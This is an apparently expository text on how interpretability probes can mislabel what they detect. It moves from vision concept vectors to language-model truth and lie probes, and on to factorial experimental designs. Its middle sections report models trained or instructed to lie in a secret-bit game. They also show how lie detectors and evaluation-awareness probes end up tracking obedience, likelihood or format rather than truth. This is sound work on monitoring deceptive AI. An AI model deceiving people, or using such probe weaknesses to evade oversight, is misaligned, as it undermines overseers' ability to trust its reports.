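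Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing data that resemble the network's training data. One of their experiments supports this advice. They retrained only the network's last layer to reproduce the network's own predictions, and it matched just 63.7% of them with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k, although it had access to all the features of the layer below. However, probing data that resemble the training data also share its accidental correlations between concepts, so the labels can be stable and still ambiguous.

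In most of these experiments, the correct name is unknown. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoided this problem by naming the output neurons of a ResNet-50, whose correct concepts are the 1,000 classes the network was trained to recognise. The method can use any collection of images because a caption-rating model supplies the labels. With the same network, scoring formula and 1,000 candidate names, it found the exact name for 46.2% of the neurons using CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of everyday things, 70.5% using Broden, and 95.0% using held-out images from the network's training distribution. Only the images changed, so they account for the differences in accuracy.

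### A horse detector trained without horses

These comparisons show that labels change with the data, but they don't measure how much of a concept vector reflects correlates of the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) estimated this by constructing deliberately incorrect vectors.

They used activations from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden. For "horse", the procedure is as follows.

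1. Train an ordinary linear classifier on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on other images without horses and keep 50 that it mistakes for horses.
3. Train a second classifier with these 50 mistakes as the positive examples and ordinary images without horses as the negatives.
4. Test both classifiers on new images, half of them with real horses.

The weights of the second classifier form a "false positive concept vector". No horse appears in its training images, so it can learn only features that usually accompany or resemble horses. Across the 148 concepts, these vectors averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary vectors. Since guessing gives 50%, correlated features alone were enough to achieve about three quarters of the ordinary vectors' advantage over chance. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between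 the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which are different objects found in the same room.

Some of that similarity comes from the experiment's design, because the first classifier chose the second one's training images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also define "correlate" broadly, as any feature that predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. The images mistaken for dogs suggest that the classifier was detecting features of living animals in general, and a vector that responds to animals is closer to "dog" than one that responds to lawns. The experiment shows that a classifier can be 81% accurate even when its vector is badly wrong, but not that three quarters of an ordinary vector is background.

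In a second test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test image with a random image that lacked the concept, and called the resulting score "hard accuracy". In these runs, the accuracy of ordinary classifiers fell from 83% to 55%, barely above chance. The drop may be partly due to the pasted images looking unnatural, which is a general problem with edited images.

They proposed two further metrics. The segmentation score is the share of a probe's positive evidence that comes from the part of the image containing the object. Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe's output changes, relative to the change in the activations, when someone flips the image, removes its colour, adds noise or swaps the background. This second metric separates the probes only weakly because nearly all of them scored above 0.9, as expected when most directions in a large activation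 space are almost perpendicular to any given change.

The alternative probes compute the concept vector in different ways. A "pattern" vector is the average activation on images with the concept minus the average on images without it. A "segmentation" vector is trained to predict whether the object is present at each position. A "mixed" vector is the average of the classifier and segmentation vectors. Each also has a version that gives a feature the same weight everywhere in the image.

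| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Evidence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Pattern | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Segmentation | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Mixed | 83.1% | 57.1% | 19.3% |
| Classifier, same weight everywhere | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Segmentation, same weight everywhere | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Mixed, same weight everywhere | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

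Ignoring position helps a little without reducing accuracy. The best hard accuracy is only 60.7%, and the probe that reaches it loses about ten points of ordinary accuracy. More training data improved the classifier and segmentation vectors but not the pattern vectors. If grass appears in 99 of 100 horse pictures, the hundredth is a discordant input. It hardly changes an average, so a pattern vector gains little from it, whereas a classifier can adjust its weights to fit it.

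The vectors still carry some information about dogs, mixed with other things. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues took a small step along the "dog" vector, the network's scores for dog breeds rose about 70% of the time with every kind of probe, compared with about 50% for most unrelated classes.

### Entangled directions

When two concepts are correlated, their vectors usually point in similar directions. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) show this in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties often occur together. To counter this, they train all the vectors at once, with a penalty on any pair that is not perpendicular. The vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular and on average separated images almost as well as before, although they did worse for some concepts.

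However, the method assumes that the network represents different concepts at right angles, which the photographs don't establish. If "beard" and "necktie" had identical labels, their original vectors would be identical. The penalty would push them apart, but nothing in the data would determine which one should represent "beard". The method can work on CelebA because some men in the dataset have a beard or a necktie but not both.

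*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a simpler precaution for computing a vector for an unwanted artifact, such as a ruler in photographs of moles. All the training images should come from one class, such as malignant moles. Otherwise the pattern vector mixes the ruler with the signs of malignancy correlated with it.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) show that the correlation can lie entirely in the probing data. They trained a skin-cancer network on images without a microscope artifact, then probed it with datasets to which they had added the artifact as a synthetic mark. Across these datasets, the correlation between the mark and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The network could not have learned to rely on the mark, because its training images did not contain it. Yet the importance that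 a linear probe assigned to the mark rose with the correlation, up to 12% of the total for 18 concepts and classes.

Their own method, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains once the others are taken into account. It attributed less than 1% to the mark in the last two layers. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that variation shared by correlated concepts cannot be uniquely attributed to one of them, so ICON assigns it by convention to the strongest contributor. This is sensible for screening because it removes many false alarms. Exact aliases contribute equally, however, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

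### When a correlate is good enough

One could argue that none of this matters in practice, because if opaque lungs and a hospital's markings nearly always occur together, a unit that tracks one also tracks the other, and either name will do.

Someone who predicts when a unit will be active, or uses it to sort images from the same source, loses at most d in accuracy by choosing the wrong name for the unit, where d is the share of discordant inputs.

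To see where the reply fails, take a hypothetical version of the chest X-ray example of Yan and colleagues. The probing data are 10,000 X-rays, and a unit named "lung opacity" in fact responds only to one hospital's markings:

| | Markings (unit active) | No markings (unit inactive) |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque lungs | 1,900 | 100 |
| Clear lungs | 100 | 7,900 |

The unit's label has an accuracy of 98% and an IoU of 0.90, far above the scores in Network Dissection. As long as new X-rays come from the same mix of hospitals and patients, the unit will continue to detect 95% of the opaque lungs.

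Suppose a developer wants to know why the network missed a case of pneumonia. As a detector of opacity, the unit is wrong on 200 X-rays: the 100 opaque lungs without markings and the 100 clear lungs with them. These are also the only X-rays on which the two names differ, so the wrong name fails on exactly the images whose errors need explaining. A developer who relied on it would look for faint or unusual opacities, when the unit actually missed the case because the patient's X-ray came from another hospital and lacked the markings.

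Editing the network goes wrong in a similar way. A developer who strengthens the unit to catch more opacities would raise the pneumonia score of everyone with the markings, including the 100 with clear lungs. Another developer who wants to remove hospital shortcuts would leave the unit in place because of its label. Erogullari and colleagues observed such side effects in real networks. When they used the ordinary "necktie" vector to add a necktie to a portrait, the image generator also added a moustache and glasses. They also trained a network to recognise blond hair on photographs in which a timestamp was correlated with blond hair and a white box often appeared with the timestamp. Subtracting the ordinary timestamp vector made the network slightly more accurate on timestamped photographs but much less accurate on clean ones. The perpendicular vector worked well on both, which was possible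 because the box and the timestamp appeared together only some of the time.

The correlation can disappear in new data. If the network is used at a hospital that doesn't use the markings, the unit is never active. If 20% of patients there have opaque lungs, the name is still 80% accurate, even though the unit detects none of them. Rane and colleagues studied a brain-scan network that relied on a similar correlate. It distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its final layer mainly to sex. When they retrained it on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance.

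Even someone who only wants predictions has to know that the correlation still holds. To check, they have to look in the new data for X-rays that have one concept without the other, and those X-rays would also show which concept the unit responds to.

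## Truth and lie probes whose labels coincide with something else

Developers train language models to be honest and to follow instructions. In most data that researchers can easily collect, the true answer is therefore also the answer that the instructions call for and the one the model is most likely to give. A probe trained on this data may track obedience or likelihood instead of truth, and nobody will notice until the model lies and the three no longer coincide. A lie detector has to work in exactly those cases, so mislabeling such a probe as a truth probe does harm there.

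### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the problem in a game simple enough to separate the candidate concepts completely. The system prompt, a standing instruction before the user's message, states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the flag's value. A model that plays well tells an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, in a code that changes on every trial.

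Some of the models learned the game through reinforcement learning, which rewarded true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. Others had no such training, only a system prompt with instructions to deceive rivals.

Each trial has four labels. In this example, the flag is 1 and the code is L for 0 and K for 1.

| Label | What it records | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
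| Prescribed answer | the bit that a good player reports | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Given answer | the bit that the model actually reports | depends on the model | depends on the model |

Suppose a researcher wants a truth probe and trains one to predict the secret bit from the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. The researcher uses only ally trials, because the model has no reason to lie to allies. On these trials the secret bit and the prescribed answer are aliased, so training on either label produces the same probe, and the trials give no reason to call it a "truth probe" rather than a "prescribed-answer probe". If the model never makes a mistake with allies, "given-answer probe" is a third candidate.

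Rival trials separate the first two names, because there the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. AUROC is the share of pairs with different labels that the probe puts in the right order. Replacing truth with the prescribed answer swaps the labels in every pair but leaves the probe's scores alone. Each pair that was in the right order is now in the wrong order, and vice versa. So on rival trials,

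AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth.

A probe that scores 0.1 as a truth detector scores 0.9 as a detector of the prescribed answer. Jayabahu measured both scores in 751 combinations of model and layer, and their sums differed from one only by rounding error. This result checks only the software, because the labels guarantee that the two scores sum to one.

### Two readings of a score near zero

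One of the reward-trained models, a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B, gave false answers on every rival trial that Jayabahu evaluated. The probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 at the final layer, averaged over three training runs.

The probe may have been tracking the prescribed answer while the model still contained the information, so the result does not establish that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The score is evidence against lost information, because a probe with no information about the bit would order the pairs at random and score about 0.5, whereas this one put nearly every pair in reverse order. But the score is only weak evidence that the model represents the truth as such. In a game with two possible answers, predicting a false answer is enough to work out the true one, so a probe that only anticipated the model's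 answer would get the same score.

A better test is to train a new probe on activations from both ally and rival trials, with the secret bit as the label. Truth and the prescribed answer now differ on about half the training examples. On the same held-out rival trials, this mixed probe had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs.

The mixed probe was not the ally-trained probe with its sign reversed. A reversed probe would do well on rivals but get allies wrong, which the mixed probe's training data penalise. In four reward-trained models, the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer, while a reversal would give −1.

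The random codes address another alias, the symbol the model is about to produce. If the model answered "1" or "0", the prescribed answer would determine that symbol, and a probe placed just before the answer might read only the symbol. When the code changes on every trial, the letter the model produces is almost uncorrelated with the prescribed answer. In one model, Mistral-7B, separate probes at the final layer recovered the letter with an AUROC of 0.975 and the truth with an AUROC of 1.000, so the activations contained both.

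The contrast between the two ways of training a probe appears in several models:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
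| Mistral-7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models had each learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, which is why their answers to rivals were false about half the time. Their ally-trained probes mostly ranked the truth correctly, even though the labels coincided just as they did for the other models. When labels coincide, a probe may therefore follow either the truth or the prescribed answer, and which one it follows can differ between layers of the same network. In the reward-trained Gemma model, for example, the ally-trained probe ranked rival trials by the truth in the middle layers and reversed the order only in the later ones.

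### What the mixed probe recovered

The mixed probe was trained on rival trials with correct labels, but also on more examples (700, compared with roughly 350). Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers of examples, so the experiment shows that a linear probe can recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of that sentence, which the model carries along without treating it as true or false. Jayabahu therefore tested prompts from which the model has to infer the bit. For example, a prompt might say that one queue holds 74 items, another holds 21, and the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. In Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. For an inferred bit, it was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which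 is evidence against simple copying.

But this model was following instructions rather than trained by reward. It deceived rivals on only 54.5% of trials and answered allies correctly on 73.3%. Three attempts to use reward to train a model to play the inferred-bit game failed. Nobody has yet shown a reliable reward-trained liar and a near-zero score together for a fact that the model must work out.

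This follow-up also shows that an experiment designed to remove one alias can easily introduce another. The prompts normally used two opposite rules, "more than" and "fewer than". With only the first rule, the bit is the same as whether the first quantity is larger. As a check, Jayabahu trained a probe on prompts that used only that rule. At layers 16 and 20, it scored 1.000 on new prompts with the same rule and 0.000 on prompts with the opposite rule.

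### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often compare probe scores across prompts, models or stages of training. They can train a new probe for each condition (refitting) or train one probe and use it everywhere (freezing). A change in a refitted probe's score may come from the network or from the new probe.

Jayabahu compared the two approaches by giving Llama-3.1-8B 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals, one of which served as the reference. For the other 14, refitted ally-trained probes had AUROCs for truth ranging from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which suggests that some wordings invert the model's representation of truth. However, a single probe fitted on the reference wording and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14.

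The gap was widest with the strictest wording, which required a lie on every rival request. With that wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly. The equivalence class in the pets example was a list of hypothetical rules, but this one contains two actual probes that agree on all the ally evidence and disagree almost completely about rivals.

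The model's behaviour did not explain the spread in probe scores. Under two of the wordings, it lied to rivals in 80.3% and 80.5% of trials, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

A frozen probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu took mixed probes from the game with a stated bit and applied them to the game with an inferred bit, one fell to 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. The information was present, but the old direction no longer recovered it. Freezing a probe helps to locate the source of a change, but it does not guarantee that the direction keeps its meaning in a new task.

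### Lie detectors and role-play

Jayabahu deliberately built into the game one main alternative to truth as an explanation of what a probe detects. Published lie detectors may have several unplanned alternatives. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for them in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) by having models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*.

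Von Klinski and colleagues asked three models 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question twice, truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely as one of 15 characters, for a total of 8,916 responses. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its default role as an assistant. A probe that tracks the character's beliefs is therefore wrong by this definition, though it may be tracking something real.

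In these data, every false answer follows a character's system prompt and every true one follows the assistant's, so the prompt alone is enough to tell whether an answer is true. Von Klinski and colleagues separated truth from the prompt by also placing both answers after the character's prompt. But the false answer is then both more likely and the one that obeys the prompt, so truth is inversely correlated with likelihood and with obedience.

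They built three more test sets to examine such concepts one at a time. In each set, a concept that usually accompanies true statements accompanies false ones instead.

- **Likelihood** (200 examples): the model sees a quiz in which wrong answers have been earning points, which makes the next wrong answer more likely than the right one.
- **Persona belief** (200 examples): the model plays someone who privately believes, for example, that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves the model free to agree or disagree.
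- **Compliance** (400 examples): the prompt demands a format such as square brackets. The false answer uses it and the true answer does not.

von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, or nine if one counts both versions of a probe trained on factual statements. The table lists their AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B by what each probe's training data contrast. In the first two columns of scores, the answers follow either the prompts that produced them or the same character's prompt.

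| Contrast in the training data | Original prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
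| Role-play with and without a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
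| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With the original prompts, six of the nine earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when both answers followed the same character's prompt.

Unnatural answers alone do not explain the failure of the "Did you lie?" probe. The true answers looked unnatural there because the model had not written them in character. But when von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the assistant's prompt, where the false ones are equally out of place, the probe scored 0.991. Its performance seems to depend on whether truth agrees with likelihood and compliance or opposes them.

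The probes had the most trouble with the compliance test, where every earlier probe but one scored below 0.4. The exception, the "Are you being deceptive?" probe, scored 0.956, but it had scored 0.196 with the original prompts and 0.000 on persona belief, so it is hardly a good truth detector. In the compliance test, every true answer breaks the required format and every false one follows it, so a probe that detected only broken formatting instructions would score 1.000. A low score on this test is a reason to doubt that a probe tracks truth, but a high score is little evidence that it does unless the probe also does well where truth and compliance agree.

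### Training data in which truth and obedience conflict

The new probe does well in both situations. von Klinski and colleagues trained it on simple facts about the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary and the symbols of chemical elements. Two thirds of the data are true and false statements, half of them negated ("The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia"). The rest are questions that the model is told to answer wrongly. In one example, the system prompt says always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both "Yes" and "No" answers, labeled by whether they are correct. The model gave the wrong answer it was told to give more than 99% of the probability it divided between the two, so the correct answer to these questions is neither the compliant one nor the likelier one.

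Adding them, without the chemical symbols, to the chat-format probe's training data raised its AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000 on the compliance test and from 0.885 to 0.975 when both answers followed the character's prompt. The first result is unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge, because they designed the training data to break that correlation. The second is better evidence because the training data contained no characters. But the new question format may account for some of the improvement, since the researchers did not train a comparison probe on the same number of extra questions without the order to answer wrongly.

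Results on two other models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, show that a probe's training data do not determine what it tracks. The probe trained on answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt scored 0.032 on the compliance test with Llama, 0.989 with Gemma 3 and 0.355 with Gemma 4. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests but only 0.171 when both answers came after the character's prompt, so something other than the three tested concepts must have affected its scores. The new probe also has weaknesses. When both answers came after the prompt for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter, it scored 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3.

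A model's judgement of its own answer also correlates with truth. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, points out that the usual comparison is between correct answers the model endorses and wrong answers it rejects. The informative cases are wrong answers the model endorses, such as 197 for 14 × 14, and correct answers it rejects. A correctness probe should rank the rejected correct answers higher, while a self-judgement probe should rank the endorsed wrong answers higher. Lu concludes that self-judgement makes it substantially ambiguous what correctness probes measure, even when they transfer across subjects.

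### Probes trained on pairs of instructions

Two probes in the table come from a popular method whose labels don't depend on whether a statement is true. The researcher inserts the same factual statement as the model's response to two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive, and trains a probe to predict which instruction was present. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, also remove the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of each response, so that the remaining text doesn't reveal whether the statement turns out to be true.

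They trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' AUROC on deception datasets, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts and 2.7% for the layer. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

The effect is large enough to change a conclusion about the model. One dataset used by Natarajan and colleagues contains questions on which the model has an incentive to lie about facts it knows. On this dataset, the standard pair of instructions, to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, produced a probe with an AUROC of 0.374, which is below chance. A pair about giving a convenient answer instead of the truth produced a probe with an AUROC of 0.697. They picked the second pair after seeing the results, but when they repeatedly split the dataset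 in half and chose the best pair on one half, it was the same pair nine times out of ten.

In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked about the faults in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe classified the answer as deceptive. A probe trained with an instruction to state the opposite of the facts classified the same answer as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may classify an answer as deceptive when it departs from what the role requires.

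They conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The training label supports a more modest description, which is that the prompt contained a deceptive instruction. How often this coincides with lying depends on how obedient the model is. Suppose a model lies at rate h when told to be honest and at rate d when told to deceive. If both instructions are equally common, Jayabahu shows that the labels "told to deceive" and "lied" agree on a share

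½[(1 − h) + d]

of the trials. For a Llama model with h = 0.118 and d = 0.688, this is 0.785, so about a fifth of the trials are discordant. For a perfectly obedient model it is 1, and the two labels are aliased.

Jayabahu used the discordant trials to test whether an instruction probe tracks actual lying in the ally and rival game. The instructions had five wordings, and each probe was trained on four and tested on the fifth. Only two of the five tests had at least 25 trials in which the model obeyed an instruction to lie and at least 25 in which it disobeyed. In those two tests, the final-layer probes had AUROCs of 0.607 and 0.080 for ranking lies above truthful answers. Whether a probe tended to rank lies above or below truthful answers therefore depended on the wordings.

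### Checking for length is not checking for format

A common defence against confounders is to show that a probe beats simple rules based on the most likely ones. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used this defence in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, a study of models' ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Their probe on Llama 3.3 70B separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters, and 0.517 for random directions. They inferred that the probe was detecting meaningful features of evaluation rather than exploiting spurious correlations.

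The comparison rules out length or special characters as the whole explanation, but it cannot rule out a confounder that nobody measured. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure, and that the probe classified some users' maths questions as tests.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) examined format directly, using the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. A standard probe was trained to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests of similar length. The training data for a second probe also included ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions and test material in conversational form. The table gives the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

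| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test material in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was tracking format. Formal language was not the cause, because rewriting the ordinary requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect on the probe. Researchers studying evaluation awareness have begun to respond to this result, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites it as a reason for controlling for format.

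This does not prove that the probe of Nguyen and colleagues tracks format, because they used a larger model and trained the probe on answers to a question about being tested. The second probe may not detect evaluation either, because it could have succeeded by recognising which collection a text came from. All the conversational test material came from the opening lines of one collection of dialogues, which Devbunova describes as a proxy, and both kinds of ordinary request came from another collection.

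### Lost information or a wrong name

Jayabahu's mixed probe suggests a test for any probe that fails, which is to train another on the same activations with examples that separate the candidate concepts. If the new probe succeeds on new data, the activations contained the information. Natarajan and colleagues similarly trained probes on part of each of their ten deception datasets. On nine of the ten, these probes scored at least 0.993 on the held-out part, while the standard probe averaged 0.689 over all ten. The activations therefore did distinguish honest from deceptive responses. But a probe trained and tested on one dataset can rely on correlations specific to that dataset, so the high scores do not show that these probes detected deception itself.

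If the new probe fails, the conclusion is less clear. In two runs of the inferred-bit game on Llama-3.1-8B, the mixed probe reached only 0.872 and 0.958. The model answered allies correctly about half the time, no better than guessing. The model may not have inferred the bit, or it may have represented the bit in a way that a linear probe could not fully decode.

A difference in behaviour can also be mistaken for a loss of information. An ally-trained probe scored 0.000 on a reward-trained Llama model and at least 0.985 on the same model when it was only told to lie. But the instructed model lied to rivals only 73.5% of the time, so the gap in scores did not show that reward training had taught the model to conceal the truth. Jayabahu then found eight pairs from other model families in which the reward-trained and instructed versions both lied to every rival and told every ally the truth.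 The probe scored 0.000 on both members of every pair.

None of this shows that aliasing explains the low scores in earlier work, and Jayabahu does not claim that it does. Those studies used different tasks and labels, and reinforcement learning may really have changed the representations in some of them.

Recovering the truth from a model's activations also doesn't show that the model uses it. Jayabahu added each probe's direction to the activations of the instructed Gemma model at layer 32, in varying amounts. When the secret bit was 1, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged from 16% to 93% with the ally-trained direction. With the mixed direction, which recovered the truth better, it ranged only from 37% to 52%.

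Mixed training also requires examples of deception where someone knows the truth. Researchers can produce these in a game, but developers who want to monitor a model they have not yet caught lying may have none.

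## Controlled stimuli and counterfactual pairs

Jayabahu could tell a truth probe from a prescribed-answer probe because the game included rivals. Most probing data contain no such group, so researchers have to find or make inputs on which their candidate concepts differ.

### All four combinations of two concepts

Two binary concepts have four combinations of labels, called cells. In a factorial design, the researcher collects inputs for every cell, ideally in equal numbers. For the pets unit, these could be 50 photographs each of pets indoors, pets outdoors, rooms without pets and outdoor scenes without pets. The share of photographs in each cell that activate the unit shows which of the four rules it follows.

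Experimenters usually summarise the four activation rates as effects. The effect of "pet" is the rate on photographs with pets minus the rate on photographs without them. The interaction is the rate on photographs with both concepts or neither minus the rate on photographs with only one.

| Rule the unit follows | Effect of "pet" | Effect of "indoors" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 1 | 0 | 0 |
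| indoors | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| pet and indoors | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| pet or indoors | ½ | ½ | −½ |

Only the interaction between the concepts distinguishes an "and" unit from an "or" unit, so reporting each concept's separate effect is not enough.

The four rates can also be estimated from cells of unequal size, but the smallest cell limits the precision. When the cells are equal in size, half of the inputs are discordant and the two concepts are uncorrelated, so the variance inflation factor is at its minimum of 1.

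The drawback is that a score on balanced data doesn't predict the score on ordinary data. If a unit follows "pet and indoors", the name "pet" is wrong only for pets outdoors, so it is right for 75% of balanced photographs. If only one ordinary photograph in a hundred shows a pet outdoors, the same name is right for 99% of ordinary photographs. A researcher who knows how common each of the four cells is in ordinary data can calculate the ordinary score from the rates in those cells.

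### Many concepts and fractional designs

Crossing k concepts gives 2^k cells, so ten concepts need 1,024 kinds of photograph. Industrial experimenters have the same problem when they vary temperatures and chemical concentrations, and often run only a chosen fraction of the cells.

Suppose we add "close-up" to the list and take four photographs instead of eight. We write + if a concept is present and − if it is absent, and choose the photographs so that the sign for "close-up" is always the product of the other two. The last column gives the activation of a unit that responds to "pet and indoors", whether or not the photograph is a close-up.

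| Photograph | Pet | Indoors | Close-up | Pet × indoors | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a flower in a garden, close up | − | − | + | + | 0 |
| a dog far off on a beach | + | − | − | − | 0 |
| a wide view of an empty kitchen | − | + | − | − | 0 |
| a cat on a sofa, close up | + | + | + | + | 1 |

The activation rate is ½ on the close-ups and 0 on the other photographs, so "close-up" appears to have an effect of ½, as large as the effects of "pet" and "indoors". Because the column for "close-up" is identical to the column for pet × indoors, the calculation returns the sum of their two effects and cannot separate them.

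Statisticians call such effects aliased. Two aliased concepts have the same label on every input, but here no two of the three concepts are correlated, because each pair agrees on exactly two of the four photographs. A dataset can therefore have no correlated pairs of concepts and still not determine the explanation. Four combinations of the concepts are missing, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit the data, including "pet and close-up" and "all three".

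*Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, gives a quick way to list the aliases. With the concepts numbered 1, 2 and 3, the design is written 3 = 12, where 12 is the product of columns 1 and 2. Any column multiplied by itself is all plus signs, so multiplying both sides by 1 gives 13 = 2, and multiplying by 2 gives 23 = 1. Each concept is therefore aliased with the interaction of the other two. Users of the design accept this by assuming that interactions are small, which the handbook calls "sparsity of effects".

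That assumption is risky for neural networks. A unit may add evidence for pets to evidence for rooms and activate only when the sum passes a threshold. Such a unit computes "and" if the threshold is high and "or" if it is low. In both cases, the interaction is as large as the effects of the two concepts.

Running the other four cells solves this problem. *Generators and defining relationships*, a guide to designing experiments, recommends doing so when a fraction of the design gives a surprising result. In the other half of our example, "close-up" has an effect of −½, which cancels the +½ from the first half, so its average effect over all eight photographs is zero.

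Larger designs can be less ambiguous. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes an experiment on the stability of a chemical product that tests four factors in eight runs instead of sixteen. No factor is aliased with a two-factor interaction, but the two-factor interactions are aliased with each other in pairs, such as acid × catalyst with temperature × monomer. A researcher can use a design like this to find the few concepts that affect a unit, then test those concepts in every combination. Random assignment, as with Jayabahu's changing answer codes, gives roughly the same balance with enough inputs.

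### Pairs that differ in one concept

A factorial design balances only the concepts its designer listed. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives an example of a concept that is easy to miss. Owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so a network could learn to tell pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image. Adding phone pictures of dogs on beaches would separate "pet" from "indoors" but not from "taken with a phone".

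A counterfactual pair deals with this by starting from a single photograph. If an editor removes the dog and changes nothing else, the camera, the light and the furniture stay the same in both versions, whether or not anyone listed them. Linguists use minimal pairs of words or sentences for the same reason.

Each counterfactual pair tests a concept in only one setting. Removing the dog from an image of a living room switches off both a "pet" unit and a "pet and indoors" unit. Removing a dog from an image of a beach switches off both a "pet" unit and a "pet or indoors" unit. Together, the two pairs cover all four combinations of pet and setting, and of these three units, only the "pet" unit switches off in both pairs.

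*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes several ways to make counterfactual images. Some methods directly change the hue, texture or shape in a picture. Another, CaCE, uses an image generator to produce versions with and without a concept, then measures how much a classifier's output changes. One could measure the change in a unit's activation instead.

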